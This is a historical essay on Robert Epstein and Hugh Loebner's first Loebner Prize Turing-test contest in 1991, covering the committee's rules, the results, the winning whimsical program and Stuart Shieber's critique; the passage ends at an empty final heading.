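# Robert Epstein and the first Loebner Prize contest of 1991

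## How Epstein and Loebner turned the Turing test into a contest

The Loebner Prize is a competition for computer programs that hold typed conversations, with an award for the program that seems most human. The first contest took place on 8 November 1991 at The Computer Museum in Boston. Robert Epstein, the psychologist who founded the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, directed it. Hugh Loebner, who ran a company that made portable dance floors and folding table legs, paid for the prize. Ten members of the public exchanged typed messages with hidden partners, some of which were programs and some people, and ranked the partners by how human they seemed.

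The organisers billed the contest as the first real administration of the Turing test, although Kenneth Colby and colleagues had run a smaller experiment of the kind in 1972, in which psychiatrists tried to tell a program imitating a paranoid patient from real patients. Nobody had made the test a public competition before, and Epstein's committee spent almost two years working out how to do so. Most of the later quarrel about the prize stems from choices the committee made then.

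### Turing's proposal, and ELIZA

The English mathematician Alan Turing set out the test in a 1950 paper called "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden partners, a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. The judge may ask about anything. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, served as a referee at the 1991 contest and became its best-known critic. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) reconstructs the argument behind the test as being that we credit people with intelligence because of how they converse, so we should do the same for anything that converses indistinguishably from a person. Passing is enough to show intelligence, but a machine could fail and still be intelligent, since it might not talk like us.

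Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. A machine that just fits the prediction fools the interrogator three times in ten, compared with five in ten if the interrogator were guessing. People often misstate this prediction. Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009) quote the figure correctly in their introduction to *Parsing the Turing Test*, but in the book's first chapter Epstein paraphrases it as the interrogator being fooled "most of the time", which is a much stronger claim. The 70 per cent was a forecast, not a pass mark, and Turing did not say how many judges a machine had to fool, or how often. That became a practical problem once $100,000 depended on the answer.

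The best-known conversational program before the contest was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT between 1964 and 1966. It looks for keywords in what the user types and either picks a stock reply or repeats the user's words with the pronouns swapped, as a therapist might to draw out a patient. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reprints a sample conversation from Weizenbaum in which a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA replies "Your boyfriend made you come here".

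### Two accounts of the founding

By Epstein's account, he and his old friend Loebner were walking to dinner in Manhattan in 1985 when Loebner told him excitedly that the Turing test should become an annual contest. Epstein recalls pressing him for details and, eventually, for money.

Loebner's account starts earlier, in 1980 and 1981, when he spent a year in Boston on a programming contract for the state of Massachusetts. There he came across MACRO, a computer language that was good at matching patterns in streams of text, and thought it ideal for analysing English. He began planning an artificial intelligence system, then realised that even if it could pass Turing's test, he would have nowhere to prove it. He never built the system, but the idea of a contest stayed with him. He told the same story to a student reporter for The Dartmouth, but the article, *Loebner competition to test computers*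 (1999), dates the idea to 1988 and places him in Boston at that time, which probably combines two episodes.

The dates are easily reconciled, since Loebner could have had the idea for some years before Epstein heard it. The two men differ more on who made the contest happen. Epstein writes that he established it, and *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on his own website, calls him its "co-creator". Loebner says in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that Epstein asked him to let the Cambridge Center run the contest. He says he could not see at the time what the Center was for, and thought the prize would give it a reason to exist. The Center promoted behaviourism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, which studies observable behaviour and leaves inner states aside, so it suited a test that judges machines only by what they do.

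On 30 December 1988 Loebner wrote to Epstein authorising him to go ahead with the contest. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* quotes the end of the letter, where Loebner said that richer and more prestigious contests might come, but this one "will always be the oldest". It also reports that Epstein had once worked under Loebner at the University of Maryland in Baltimore County. Epstein, by then the Center's executive director, set up the competition in 1989. Middlebury College's *The Turing Test Today* dates the agreement between Loebner and the Center to 1990, perhaps because serious planning began that January.

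### Money, conditions and committee

Loebner pledged $100,000 for the first program to pass an unrestricted test, in which judges may type anything on any subject. The winner of the first contest would get only $1,500. Loebner's company, Crown Industries, helped with expenses, but others paid most of the cost of the event, including the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation, whose grants Shieber puts at $80,000. By 2003 the Center's director put Loebner's gift at $125,000, which matches the $100,000 grand prize plus a $25,000 award for a more limited test that the rules by then included.

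Accounts differ on how many conditions Loebner set. Shieber reports two, that a contest be held every year and that someone receive a prize each time, and Loebner listed the same two in 1994. In November 2002 he told Salon of a third, that the rules be acceptable to both him and the Center. The third matters most because it amounts to a veto over the contest's design. The first is undisputed. In *Letters*, Loebner (2003) described himself as "rabid" about holding the contest annually and said that the prize committee had unanimously accepted the requirement.

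The committee met every month or two from January 1990. I. Bernard Cohen, a historian of science at Harvard, chaired it for the first year, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett of Tufts University then took over. The other members were Epstein, Weizenbaum, the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis, the Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine and H. M. Parsons of the research organisation HumRRO. Loebner and Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, advised the committee. It was a distinguished group, but Epstein later wrote that "none of us knew what we were getting into". Shieber complained that nobody on the committee was then doing research in artificial intelligence or language processing, a gap he says it later filled.

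### Why the committee dropped Turing's pairs

Turing's setup has one machine, one human and one judge. The committee spent a long time on it but abandoned it for two reasons that Epstein gives.

With several programs competing, each would need its own confederate, the hidden human the judge compares it with. A program paired with a dull or eccentric confederate would have an advantage over one paired with a lively talker, and the committee concluded that no amount of advance testing could make the pairs equal. Pairing also gave no way to rank the programs, because each would compete only against its own confederate, and Loebner's terms required a winner every year.

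So the committee put the programs and people in one pool. About ten judges face the same number of terminals, knowing only that programs control at least two and people control at least two. Each judge spends about 15 minutes at each terminal, in a scrambled order, until every judge has talked to every terminal. The design is modeled on the double-blind experiment. Committee members knew which terminal was which, so they kept away from the judges during the contest and left them with referees, who were experts but did not know. In his introduction to the 2009 book, Epstein notes that Turing proposed a revised test in 1952 with a quite similar structure.

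Working out how to score the contest took months more. Epstein programmed several of the rating scales common in the social sciences, ran simulated contests with them and found the results disappointing. A yes-or-no verdict from a single judge seemed far too little evidence for announcing a thinking machine, but nobody could say whether ten verdicts would be enough, or a hundred. With help from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the committee settled on a simpler method. Each judge ranks the terminals from least to most human-like. The program with the highest median rank wins the year's prize, even if all the programs did badly. If its median rank equals or exceeds that of a human confederate, it has passed the test. In a memo to the committee in May 1991, Epstein listed "The press will understand it" as one of the method's advantages.

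Each judge also draws a line across the list between the supposed humans and the supposed computers. The line does not affect the prize. The committee wanted it to record which programs judges mistook for humans and which confederates they mistook for computers.

### A worked example

Suppose five judges rank five terminals from 1 (least human-like) to 5 (most human-like). Two human confederates, Ann and Ben, each operate one terminal, and programs control the other three. Ann chats, while Ben replies in long, accurate paragraphs.

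| Terminal | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 |
| Program X | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Program Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Program Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

Program X seemed human to three judges, but the other two immediately recognized it as a computer. Its median rank is 4 and Ben's is 3, so X has passed. If Judge 1 draws the line between computers and humans just below X, that judge has also misclassified X as a human and Ben as a computer.

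If Ben were replaced by a more relaxed talker whom every judge ranked above X, X would fail even if it typed exactly the same words. It would drop to a rank of 3 with the first three judges, and its median would fall to 3, below the new confederate's median of 4. A program needs to match only one confederate, so the standard for passing depends on the most machine-like of them. The committee had dropped Turing's pairs because it could not match humans to programs. Its own design solved that problem for the annual prize, since all the programs face the same confederates, but whether a program passes still depends on who the confederates are.

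The choice of average matters because, in the table, X beats Ben by median but clearly loses to him by mean. Shieber wrote that the prize went to the program with the "highest average rank", while Epstein writes of medians. But Epstein puts the word "median" in square brackets when he quotes his memo of May 1991, so he seems to have added it later. Hutchens, who entered programs in a later contest, also stated the rule in medians, twelve years before the revised version of Epstein's 1992 AI Magazine essay came out. Most likely, the committee used medians and Shieber used "average" loosely.

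### Protecting the programs

The committee expected any program of the day to fail under free questioning. "We took great pains to protect the computers," Epstein wrote, and Newell was especially insistent on this. They did so mainly by making the first contest a restricted test, in which the organisers posted one topic beside each terminal and told the judges to keep to it. Programmers picked their own topics, and the committee helped the confederates choose theirs. The topics had to be ordinary, because the committee thought a specialist program on moon rocks or the cardiovascular system would give itself away.

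A second rule required judges to avoid "trickery or guile" and to respond as they would in conversation with another person. This excluded the most efficient ways of exposing a program like ELIZA, such as typing nonsense to see whether the program would repeat it.

The choice of judges helped too. The committee wanted bright people who knew little or nothing about computer science, and found them through newspaper advertisements that required little beyond typing. Discover (1992) explained that people unused to a program's parroting and evasions could not be sure they weren't talking to a somewhat elliptical human. The interviews Seibel (1992) describes in *Turing Test, Etc* show how unused to such programs the applicants were. About forty people answered the advertisement. The interviewers sat applicants down with ELIZA, running on a laptop with no wires attached, and afterwards asked whether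 they had been talking to a human or a computer. More than half said a human. Judges from that pool were likely to make some misclassifications whatever the quality of the entries.

The committee also argued for months about how programs should type. A program could send its reply in one burst, or letter by letter with hesitations, misspellings and corrections, as a person at a keyboard would. Weizenbaum and some others thought such imitation was trivial and irrelevant. The committee let the programmers choose for the first year, and planned to have at least one confederate typing in each style so that judges could not tell people from programs by style alone.

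### The topic rule and Shieber's objection

The committee had the most trouble with the topic rule, which it was still debating the evening before the contest. Epstein asked whether a judge could ask what Michael Jordan wears if the topic was clothing, or whether that was a sneaky way to find out if the terminal could talk about basketball.

Shieber attended the committee's meeting with the referees and came away with several examples. Someone there suggested judging whether a remark was natural by whether you would say it to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic is Washington, DC, "Are there any zoos in Washington?" is fine, but asking whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket is plainly a trick. Asking whether there are any dogs there is odd, though asking whether there are many dogs sounds better. "Are there many marmosets in Washington?" is also odd, but becomes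 reasonable if the question is about the Washington zoo.

One of the referees would have disallowed the zoo question, though, because it was not strictly about the city. Here the rule about staying on topic conflicts with the rule about conversing naturally. The question about marmosets in the city is on topic but unnatural, and the detail that makes it natural also takes it off topic. People move from subject to subject when they talk, so a judge who converses naturally will keep drifting over whatever boundary the referees draw. This happened during the contest, when a judge asked Cynthia Clay, a confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". The question somewhat confused the referees behind her. She answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays.

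Shieber's deeper objection is that the committee restricted the domain of conversation rather than the task. In the domain of finance, for example, machines could already handle the task of withdrawing money from a bank account, but in 1994 only people could reliably take dictation of a request to transfer funds. Restricting the domain need not make the task any easier, just as Charles Babbage's calculating engine would have been no easier to build if it had only had to multiply even numbers. The task in the Loebner contest was to converse like a person, which takes much the same abilities whether the subject is Washington or anything else. Researchers who test language systems restrict the task instead, for example to answering questions put to a database, where they can count the errors without asking a lay judge's opinion.

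The restriction also made the result less meaningful. Turing chose conversation because it can cover almost any field of human activity, and his inference from conversation to intelligence depends on that range. Doug Lenat, who was then trying to give a computer common sense, told *Discover* that the more you restrict the questions, the harder it is to tell whether anything intelligent is answering. Dennett had warned in 1985 that tacit restrictions on what judges may ask lead people to overrate existing programs, but he then chaired a committee that imposed explicit restrictions. Epstein, however, told the *Guardian* in 1991 that Turing himself would have made the changes had he lived.

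The committee restricted the test because an open-ended one "would be a disaster", Epstein wrote. He explained that language processing was crude and, even if it had not been, there was too much to know. Any program would have lost very quickly, and Shieber agreed about the programs' chances. The committee considered the restriction temporary and talked of holding an open test perhaps every fifth year.

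Shieber's claim that the committee managed to limit neither the domain nor the task goes a little too far. A narrow subject can make conversation much easier for a program when the subject is a closed world. SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd that Hutchens describes, could discuss a simulated table of coloured blocks quite capably because the blocks were all there was to know about. But the committee had insisted on ordinary topics, which have no such limits.

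Later contests also offer some evidence of the topic rule's effect. Thomas Whalen's program, designed to answer questions on a single topic, won under the rule in 1994 but ran into trouble in 1995, when the organisers dropped it. Hutchens reports that the programs in general did considerably worse that year. The 1995 judges also worked in the computer industry and knew what to probe for, so the rule change cannot explain the whole decline. Loebner was glad to see the rule go, and in his 2003 letter he called it "the horrible rule that conversations have to be restricted".

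## The contest of 8 November 1991 and what the judges' errors show

Few programmers entered, and the committee accepted six programs. The Computer Museum reported in press releases that there had been more than 130 requests for application materials, from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. When Discover asked Epstein how many programs people had submitted, he said he was not authorised to give the number, then added that it was "not many more than were accepted".

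Those six programs ran on computers in five states and reached the museum by modem. The confederates worked behind a guarded door, and the organisers routed their messages through telephone lines outside the building so that transmission errors would not distinguish the programs from the people. The judges, seven women and three men aged 19 to 48, included an auto mechanic and a hypnotist. Dennett told the audience in his opening remarks that the contest was "still at the paper airplane stage". The audience followed the conversations on large screens in the auditorium while A. K. Dewdney, a columnist for *Scientific American*, provided commentary. Epstein puts the audience at 200, while the Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) gives almost 300, about 70 of them from the press.

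The committee had planned for ten terminals, with four confederates alongside the six programs. But none of the three rented IBM computers in the confederates' room would communicate properly with the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of attempted repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates, the smallest number it had told the judges to expect.

### How long the conversations lasted

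Shieber writes that the committee also cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven so that reporters could meet their deadlines. Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and Seibel says a conversation lasted 14 minutes.

The time stamps on the transcripts fit Epstein's figure of 13 minutes per conversation better than Shieber's figure of seven. Ten judges each talked to all eight terminals, so each terminal hosted ten conversations in turn. That would take 70 minutes at seven minutes each and 130 minutes at 13. The excerpts printed by Shieber and by Epstein and colleagues already span nearly 104 minutes, from 1:11:42 to 2:55:27. In one of Shieber's own examples, a judge's exchange with one program lasts seven minutes and eleven seconds. Shieber's figure could still be right if there were long pauses between conversations, and Epstein's may include the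 time it took to change places. Either way, the judges had longer than the five minutes in Turing's prediction.

### The results

| Topic | Hidden partner | Place | Judges who misclassified it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's clothing | Lisette Gozo, confederate | 1 | 0 |
| Shakespeare's plays | Cynthia Clay, confederate | 2 | 3 |
| Whimsical conversation | Joseph Weintraub's program | 3 | 5 |
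| Problems in romantic relationships | Peter and Kenneth Colby's program | 4 | 2 |
| Second-grade school topics | Program | 5 to 8 | 1 |
| Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | Three programs | 5 to 8 | 0 |

Weintraub, who ran a small software company in Queens, won the prize money and a bronze medal with Turing on one side and Loebner on the other. His program did not pass even the restricted test, because both confederates ranked above it, but he later advertised it as the "first to pass the Turing Test".

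The judges classified programs 60 times and got 8 wrong, or 13 per cent. They classified the human confederates 20 times and got 3 wrong, or 15 per cent. So they misidentified people at about the same rate as programs. But Weintraub's program accounted for five of the eight errors about programs, and the other five programs together were taken for human only three times in fifty.

A program fooled five of the ten judges, more than the three in ten that Turing forecast. The difference means little because the rules protected the programs and the sample was small. A program that fooled people 30 per cent of the time would fool at least five of ten judges in about 15 per cent of contests.

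The accounts differ slightly in their counts. The Computer Museum reported that four programs had fooled at least one judge, and that two judges had taken a confederate for a computer. Seibel also says that two judges mistook Clay for a computer, and that she came first overall. The table follows Epstein's essay and Shieber's paper because they agree on all these points, program by program, and *Discover* also gives their figure of three judges for Clay.

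Members of the audience did much better than the judges. Of the 77 whose judging forms Epstein collected, only five thought Weintraub's program was human, and five took Clay for a computer. They ranked the same three terminals highest as the judges did, in the same order, but on average they could not distinguish among the other five programs. People who claimed expertise in computer science did no better than the rest, which suggests that the judges' ignorance of computers did not cause their errors. Epstein's explanation is that the audience could talk to each other and the judges could not. Dewdney's commentary may have helped too. Because audience members could confer, their 77 verdicts were not independent, and one sceptic could have persuaded everyone nearby.

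### Why three judges took Clay for a computer

Clay was a writer who had answered the same newspaper advertisement as the judges. According to Seibel, the interviewers thought she might make a perfect confederate because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Her knowledge turned out to be a handicap. She often quoted long passages word for word, and her replies appeared on the screen in one burst, as a computer's might. One judge reasoned that no human would have "that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

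The committee had ruled out specialist programs because it expected their expertise to give them away. It then put a human specialist behind a terminal, and several judges took her expertise as a sign that she was a program.

Much of what Clay typed sounded human. She warned the judges that it was bad luck to name "the Scottish play", and described the "s" sounds in Lady Macbeth's speeches as "snaky". Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she amused herself by giving a different answer each time. The changing answers puzzled the onlookers, but no judge could notice them because each saw only one conversation with her.

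The order of the conversations also mattered. Rose-Ann San Martino, one of the judges, told Seibel that she talked to Clay first and could not tell whether she was a person or a computer, because she did not yet know how well a computer could converse. It became easier after she had talked to the second-grade program, which used the name Lori and answered a question about mathematics with "Acts are the way we make changes." In Turing's original arrangement, an interrogator always has a person and a machine to compare.

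### Did the instructions force some of the errors?

Shieber pointed out that the loss of two confederates could have produced errors, because the judges still expected at least two humans. If a judge correctly identified Gozo as a person but mistook Clay for a computer, the judge would have to pick a program as the second human. With all four confederates working, a judge who made the same mistake about Clay would still have had three real people to pick. Shieber thought this effect might account for one or two of the errors.

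Epstein replied in a 1992 message to committee member Harry Lewis, which Shieber prints. He wrote that two of the ten judges had marked only one terminal as human despite the instructions. Three of the five who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both confederates. Only two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer, so the instructions could have forced an error in two cases at most. Shieber answered that the first point was "hardly gratifying", that Weintraub's choice of topic explained the second, and that the third was irrelevant. He said that two possible forced errors was exactly what he had been claiming.

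Epstein's message does not match his own essay, in which three judges mistake Clay for a computer and only two rank Weintraub's program above a confederate. But his first point damages Shieber's objection more than either man seems to have noticed. With two confederates present, a judge who marks only one terminal as human must have called at least one confederate a computer. That judge has also ignored the minimum, so the minimum cannot have forced the judge's choices. If no judge misclassified Gozo, the two judges who did this account for two of the three errors about Clay. That leaves one judge whom the instructions could have pushed into mistaking a program for a human.

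The minimum also does not explain Weintraub's success. Judges 2, 3, 4, 9 and 10 called his program human. By the rankings in Epstein's essay, Judges 2, 4 and 9 placed it below both confederates, so they had already met the minimum and chose to add a third human. Judge 10 ranked it above both confederates and would have called it human under any instructions that required judges to name at least one human. Shieber was right that the design had a flaw, but the flaw probably made little difference to the result.

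### How Weintraub's program worked

The winning entry was a version of PC Therapist, a commercial program that Weintraub sold to people who wanted to vent. He got the idea in 1986 while playing with ELIZA, which he found repetitive, and spent more than three years writing the program. It used thousands of stored jokes and quotations, and some rules for rephrasing a user's words as a question.

*Discover* describes the program as more sophisticated, able to work out the grammar of each sentence and to tell, for example, that "still" in "I am still happy" does not mean "stationary". The transcripts show little sign of this. When a judge demanded a direct answer for once, the program replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?" When another judge ended a complaint with "aren't you?", it changed the pronoun and added "aren't i?" to its own question. These are the errors to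 expect from a program that swaps words without analysing the sentence.

The Computer Museum printed an exchange in which the method worked. A judge typed that they were not sure what "whimsical" meant. The program asked whether the judge thought it "absolutely normal" to be unsure, and ended by asking if that was why the judge had come. "Probably," the judge answered. The program replied, "Probably no invention came more easily to man than heaven." It had apparently matched "probably" to a stored quotation that began with it, but the result reads like a quick, odd joke, and the judge played along, replying, "I am in the clouds now."

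The program also made typing errors and corrected them at a believable speed. Epstein says it was the only entry that did this well. Another entry made a mistake, backed up, and typed the correction ten times faster than any person could.

Slow typing also helped a program by giving it fewer chances to say something no person would say. The time stamps in Epstein's excerpt from Judge 6's conversation show four replies from Weintraub's program in 339 seconds, or one every 85 seconds. In his other two excerpts, the dry martini program replies about every 21 seconds and the second-grade program about every 25. The excerpts are short, but if they are typical, a judge would see about nine replies from Weintraub's program in 13 minutes, compared with about 37 from the dry martini program and 31 from the second-grade one.

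Epstein and a student, James Pabelico, tried to predict the judges' ratings from word length, sentence length and standard readability formulas, but none of these measures worked. On one readability scale, which gives difficulty as an American school grade, Weintraub's program scored 2, the confederates 3 and 4, and the Colbys' program 6.

One judge told the program that PacMan had been more intellectually exciting. But San Martino thought the program had a personality, and she felt "a sort of sadness" when she learned that it was not a person.

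### The jester and PARRY's finesse

Epstein thought the program might have won "for the wrong reasons". It imitated a jester, he wrote, and people make allowances for jesters, as they do for small children, psychotic patients and absent-minded professors. An irrelevant reply from such a person is no reason to doubt that they are human. The sign reading "whimsical conversation" may have been enough to make judges excuse irrelevant replies.

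Shieber gives much the same diagnosis in terms of the rules. He argues that because whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, nothing a whimsical program types can count against it, even nonsense that would count as failure in a program about Burgundy. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, but Shieber told him that this broke the rule against trickery. Weintraub's second idea, asking the same question several times, also broke the rule. Shieber concluded that Weintraub had found a loophole and "heartily deserved to win".

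He named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the program with which Kenneth Colby had imitated a paranoid patient. In the 1972 experiment, as Shieber describes it, Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of typed conversations, some with PARRY and some with real paranoid patients, and asked them to pick out the simulation. The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Critics attributed this to the choice of illness, since paranoid patients often ignore questions or give unrelated answers, as a weak program does. Weizenbaum responded with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism that responded to nothing and noting that it would run on a typewriter not connected to a computer.

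A good excuse was not enough on its own, though. The second-grade program had one too, and both Epstein and Shieber mention children among the people we indulge, but it fooled only one judge. Its replies in the published excerpts are mostly "I don't know" and "As I said – I don't know", and San Martino decided it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". Weintraub's program had an excuse and also enough material to make its nonsense varied and occasionally funny.

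PARRY also complicates the organisers' claim to have run the first real Turing test. Colby's psychiatrists were experts trying to tell a machine from people through typed conversation, and they did so in a controlled experiment, unlike the Loebner judges. But in Shieber's account they read transcripts and could not ask their own questions, and they compared the program only with paranoid patients. Ahl (1983), in *The Turing Test*, recalls a 1973 conference talk by Kenneth Powell of IBM about even earlier attempts, in the 1960s, to write programs for the test. Epstein's later wording, "the first large-scale implementation", and Seibel's "first ever public trial" are easier to defend.

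### The 1992 contest

Epstein and Shieber disagreed more about whether the contest could be repaired than about why Weintraub had won. Epstein says the committee was concerned about the "whimsical" label and in 1992 favoured programs with clear subjects. This should have helped if the label had been the main problem.

The second contest took place at the Cambridge Center on 15 December 1992, with three programs instead of six. Weintraub entered under the topic "men vs. women" and won again, using what Shieber considered the same strategy. Education Week (1994) reports that several judges at this contest took a computer for a person. A win over only two other programs is weak evidence, but the strategy evidently still worked under the new topic.

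Weintraub won a third time in the next contest, with the topic "liberal or conservative". Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) lists five confederates and three programs for that contest. Judges mistook two of the confederates, whose topics were abortion and martial arts, for programs, and one judge rated Weintraub's program more human than either. Even a judge who was wrong about both would have had three other real people to choose from, so a shortage of confederates cannot have forced that mistake.

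## Whether the prize could advance artificial intelligence

Shieber used a thought experiment about Renaissance flying machines to argue that the prize could not advance artificial intelligence and would at best distract people from doing so. After Weintraub's second win, he added a postscript to his paper that ended, in reference to the thought experiment, "Bigger springs had prevailed." Shieber had refereed in the confederates' room in 1991 and had no complaint about their behaviour. He set aside philosophical objections to Turing's test, such as the claim that behaviour alone can never establish intelligence, and held that the Loebner Prize was a bad idea even if Turing was right.

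### What makes a prize work

Shieber's model of a good inducement prize, one offered in advance to get people to solve a stated problem, was the Kremer prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. Bryan Allen flew the course in 1977 in the Gossamer Condor, which Paul MacCready's team had built.

Shieber thought the Kremer Prize succeeded because its purpose was clear and its task lay just beyond the technology of the day. In 1959 nobody was actively building human-powered aircraft, and Kremer wanted people to start. By 1977 MacCready had several rivals whose planes flew substantial distances. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, anatomy and materials, so winning required very hard engineering but no new basic science. Robert Graham, an expert in the field, said at the time that man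 could fly if only someone would put up a prize.

For contrast, Shieber cites a prize that the Paris newspaper *La Justice* offered around 1912 for a non-stop human-powered flight to Versailles and back. At the time, a flight of one metre at a height of ten centimetres was enough to win an award. Nobody ever won the newspaper's prize.

The general rule is plausible, but two aviation prizes are not much evidence for it. It is also easier to see afterwards which tasks were just out of reach, though Graham's remark shows that at least one expert could tell in advance.

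### Did the Loebner Prize have a purpose?

According to the application form, the prize existed "to further the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Shieber could not see how it would, and he did not think it improved public understanding of artificial intelligence either. It had led to headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel" and to Weintraub's advertisement, which he apparently withdrew after Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf. The organisers had also told the *Guardian* that they were confident a system would pass within 10 to 20 years. Shieber considered this more of the overselling that had already hurt the field.

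Dennett told Shieber that the contest would teach little about artificial intelligence for a long time but might teach something about social psychology. Shieber replied that researchers had already published extensively on how people behave when they communicate by computer, and that the contest was not designed as a controlled experiment. Dennett had a point, since the judges who took Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare as a sign that she was a machine revealed something about people's expectations. But with ten judges and no controls, the contest could only suggest ideas for a proper study.

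Shieber could not think of a scientific goal that the prize served better than some other use of the same money would.

### The da Vinci prize

To show what happens when the task is too hard, Shieber imagines a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's lifetime, and run on Loebner's terms. Each year, whoever flies highest gets an award. Someone with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so everyone who wants to win the next contest builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress because the entrants are all still making springs.

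The harm comes from combining an impossible task with a guaranteed award. If the da Vinci prize had paid only for sustained flight, entrants using springs would have won nothing. The prize would have gone unclaimed, like the one for flying to Versailles, and would have been useless but fairly harmless. Shieber mentions only in a footnote that the Kremer prize paid nobody until someone completed the course, although his example depends on that difference.

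### Twenty-five years of progress

The committee head in the story stands for Epstein. In a speech after the 1991 contest, Epstein said he had learned that day that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA.

Shieber called this conclusion dubious. Leonardo's designs for flying machines were nearly worthless, but he also studied anatomy and the flight of birds, and such work eventually helped people to fly. None of it would have shown up in an annual jumping contest. Shieber thought artificial intelligence was at a similar stage. Its progress consisted of many small results that no single program could display. Part of that progress was learning how hard language is, and researchers who had learned this did not spend their time on the Loebner Prize.

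The absence of research laboratories from the contest is the best reason to doubt Epstein's inference. Shieber describes almost all the entrants as amateurs, with Kenneth Colby the obvious exception. Epstein was right about the programs he saw, since the winner worked much as ELIZA had. But he could learn very little from them about what the laboratories had achieved.

Shieber's defence also has a weakness. He said that the small results might lead to a dramatic demonstration at some unpredictable time, but researchers in a field that was making no progress could say the same. He did point to documented successes on restricted tasks. He also conceded that scientists can spend a long time on fruitless approaches, as they had with ELIZA in language processing.

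### Shieber's alternative

Shieber did not think better rules could fix the contest. He argued that any test easy enough for existing programs would have to be so narrow that engineering tricks would succeed better than scientific advances. His example was the Message Understanding Conferences, annual trials of language systems sponsored by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Despite years of work on the design of those tests, the entrants were still moving towards cruder methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates.

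Doug Lenat complained that restricting the questions makes intelligence harder to detect. Programs can win a tightly restricted test with tricks, but no program has a chance if the organisers loosen the restrictions to get a more meaningful result.

Shieber proposed to drop the behavioural test and use the money to reward discoveries, as the Nobel prizes do. A discovery in any field could qualify if it was original and technically sound and contributed to Turing's goal, even if it gave no advantage in a present-day Turing test. Researchers in the relevant fields would verify the results and nominate candidates to a committee of eminent people from a wider range of subjects. The committee would make an award only when a discovery deserved one.

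Shieber's proposed award would stop rewarding springs, but it would depend on a committee's judgement, whereas the Kremer prize gave inventors a definite target and left no doubt about who had hit it. John Sundman, who wrote about the Loebner prize for Salon, read the proposal as asking Loebner to hand his money to experts such as Shieber.

### Loebner's reply

Loebner answered Shieber's paper in the same issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal. He pointed out that anyone was free to found a prize, and said he looked forward "with great anticipation to The Shieber Prize".

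Loebner wrote that his primary purpose was to develop the Turing test itself. Researchers and philosophers had talked about the test for decades without taking any steps to hold one. Holding one raised questions that, to his knowledge, nobody had asked before, and he took the word "lessons" in the title of Shieber's paper as proof. Shieber had also mocked him for saying that nobody was doing anything about artificial intelligence, but Loebner said that *Computerworld* had misquoted him and that he had meant the Turing test.

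This is a good answer to the charge that the prize had no clear purpose. Epstein's committee found out only by trying that it did not know how to score the test, how to match programs with confederates or what counted as natural conversation. But the argument supports holding a few experimental contests better than it supports paying a programmer every year.

Loebner's second purpose was to advance artificial intelligence, and he defended the yearly award as a way to do so. He argued that a guaranteed prize would attract entrants because they would know they were competing against each other and not "against someone's idea of the perfect program". He thought an annual contest also answered the point about springs, because someone with a long-term plan could take the time to carry it out and still have a contest to enter at the end. He was not worried that the early winners were primitive,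 because he thought their weaknesses would encourage others to enter.

Few people entered at first. The next two contests had only three programs each, but by 2002 the number had grown to more than 40. Richard Wallace, who had won twice, told Salon that the annual prize "certainly motivated me". His program, ALICE, compared what the user typed with a very long list of patterns and gave the stored answer that fitted best. It kept no record of what the user had said earlier. Sundman called it "Eliza on steroids". Loebner was right that a dependable award would attract people, but Wallace's program was a larger version of an old technique rather than an advance in artificial intelligence.

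Loebner also defended trying to fly with springs. He suggested that an early, concerted effort might have helped people understand stress and strain sooner and build more comfortable coaches than the mail coach to Vienna, which Mozart complained in 1781 had hurt his backside. Research often produces benefits that nobody was aiming for, but this is equally true of the basic research Shieber wanted to support, so it gives no particular reason to hold a contest.

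Loebner therefore answers Shieber's premise about purpose much better than his premise about difficulty. He argued that the Turing test could be much too hard as long as somebody won something each year. He never argued that it was just beyond the programs of 1991. Shieber's example was meant to show why awarding a yearly prize goes wrong when the test is much too hard.

Loebner also hoped that the contest would measure the state of the art. In *Inverting the Turing Test*, a review of a book about the 2009 contest, Shieber (2011) objected that on Turing's test "close doesn't count". A program that does somewhat better than last year's is not necessarily closer to thinking, and may just have a better bag of tricks. Year-to-year comparisons also require stable rules and judging, which the prize did not have. Participants told Salon that the 2002 contest had unclear rules and inconsistent judges.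 Loebner himself called the quality of the entrants "gruesome" that November, and had not read the transcripts of the previous year's contest.

### Dennett's trials and the committee's resignation

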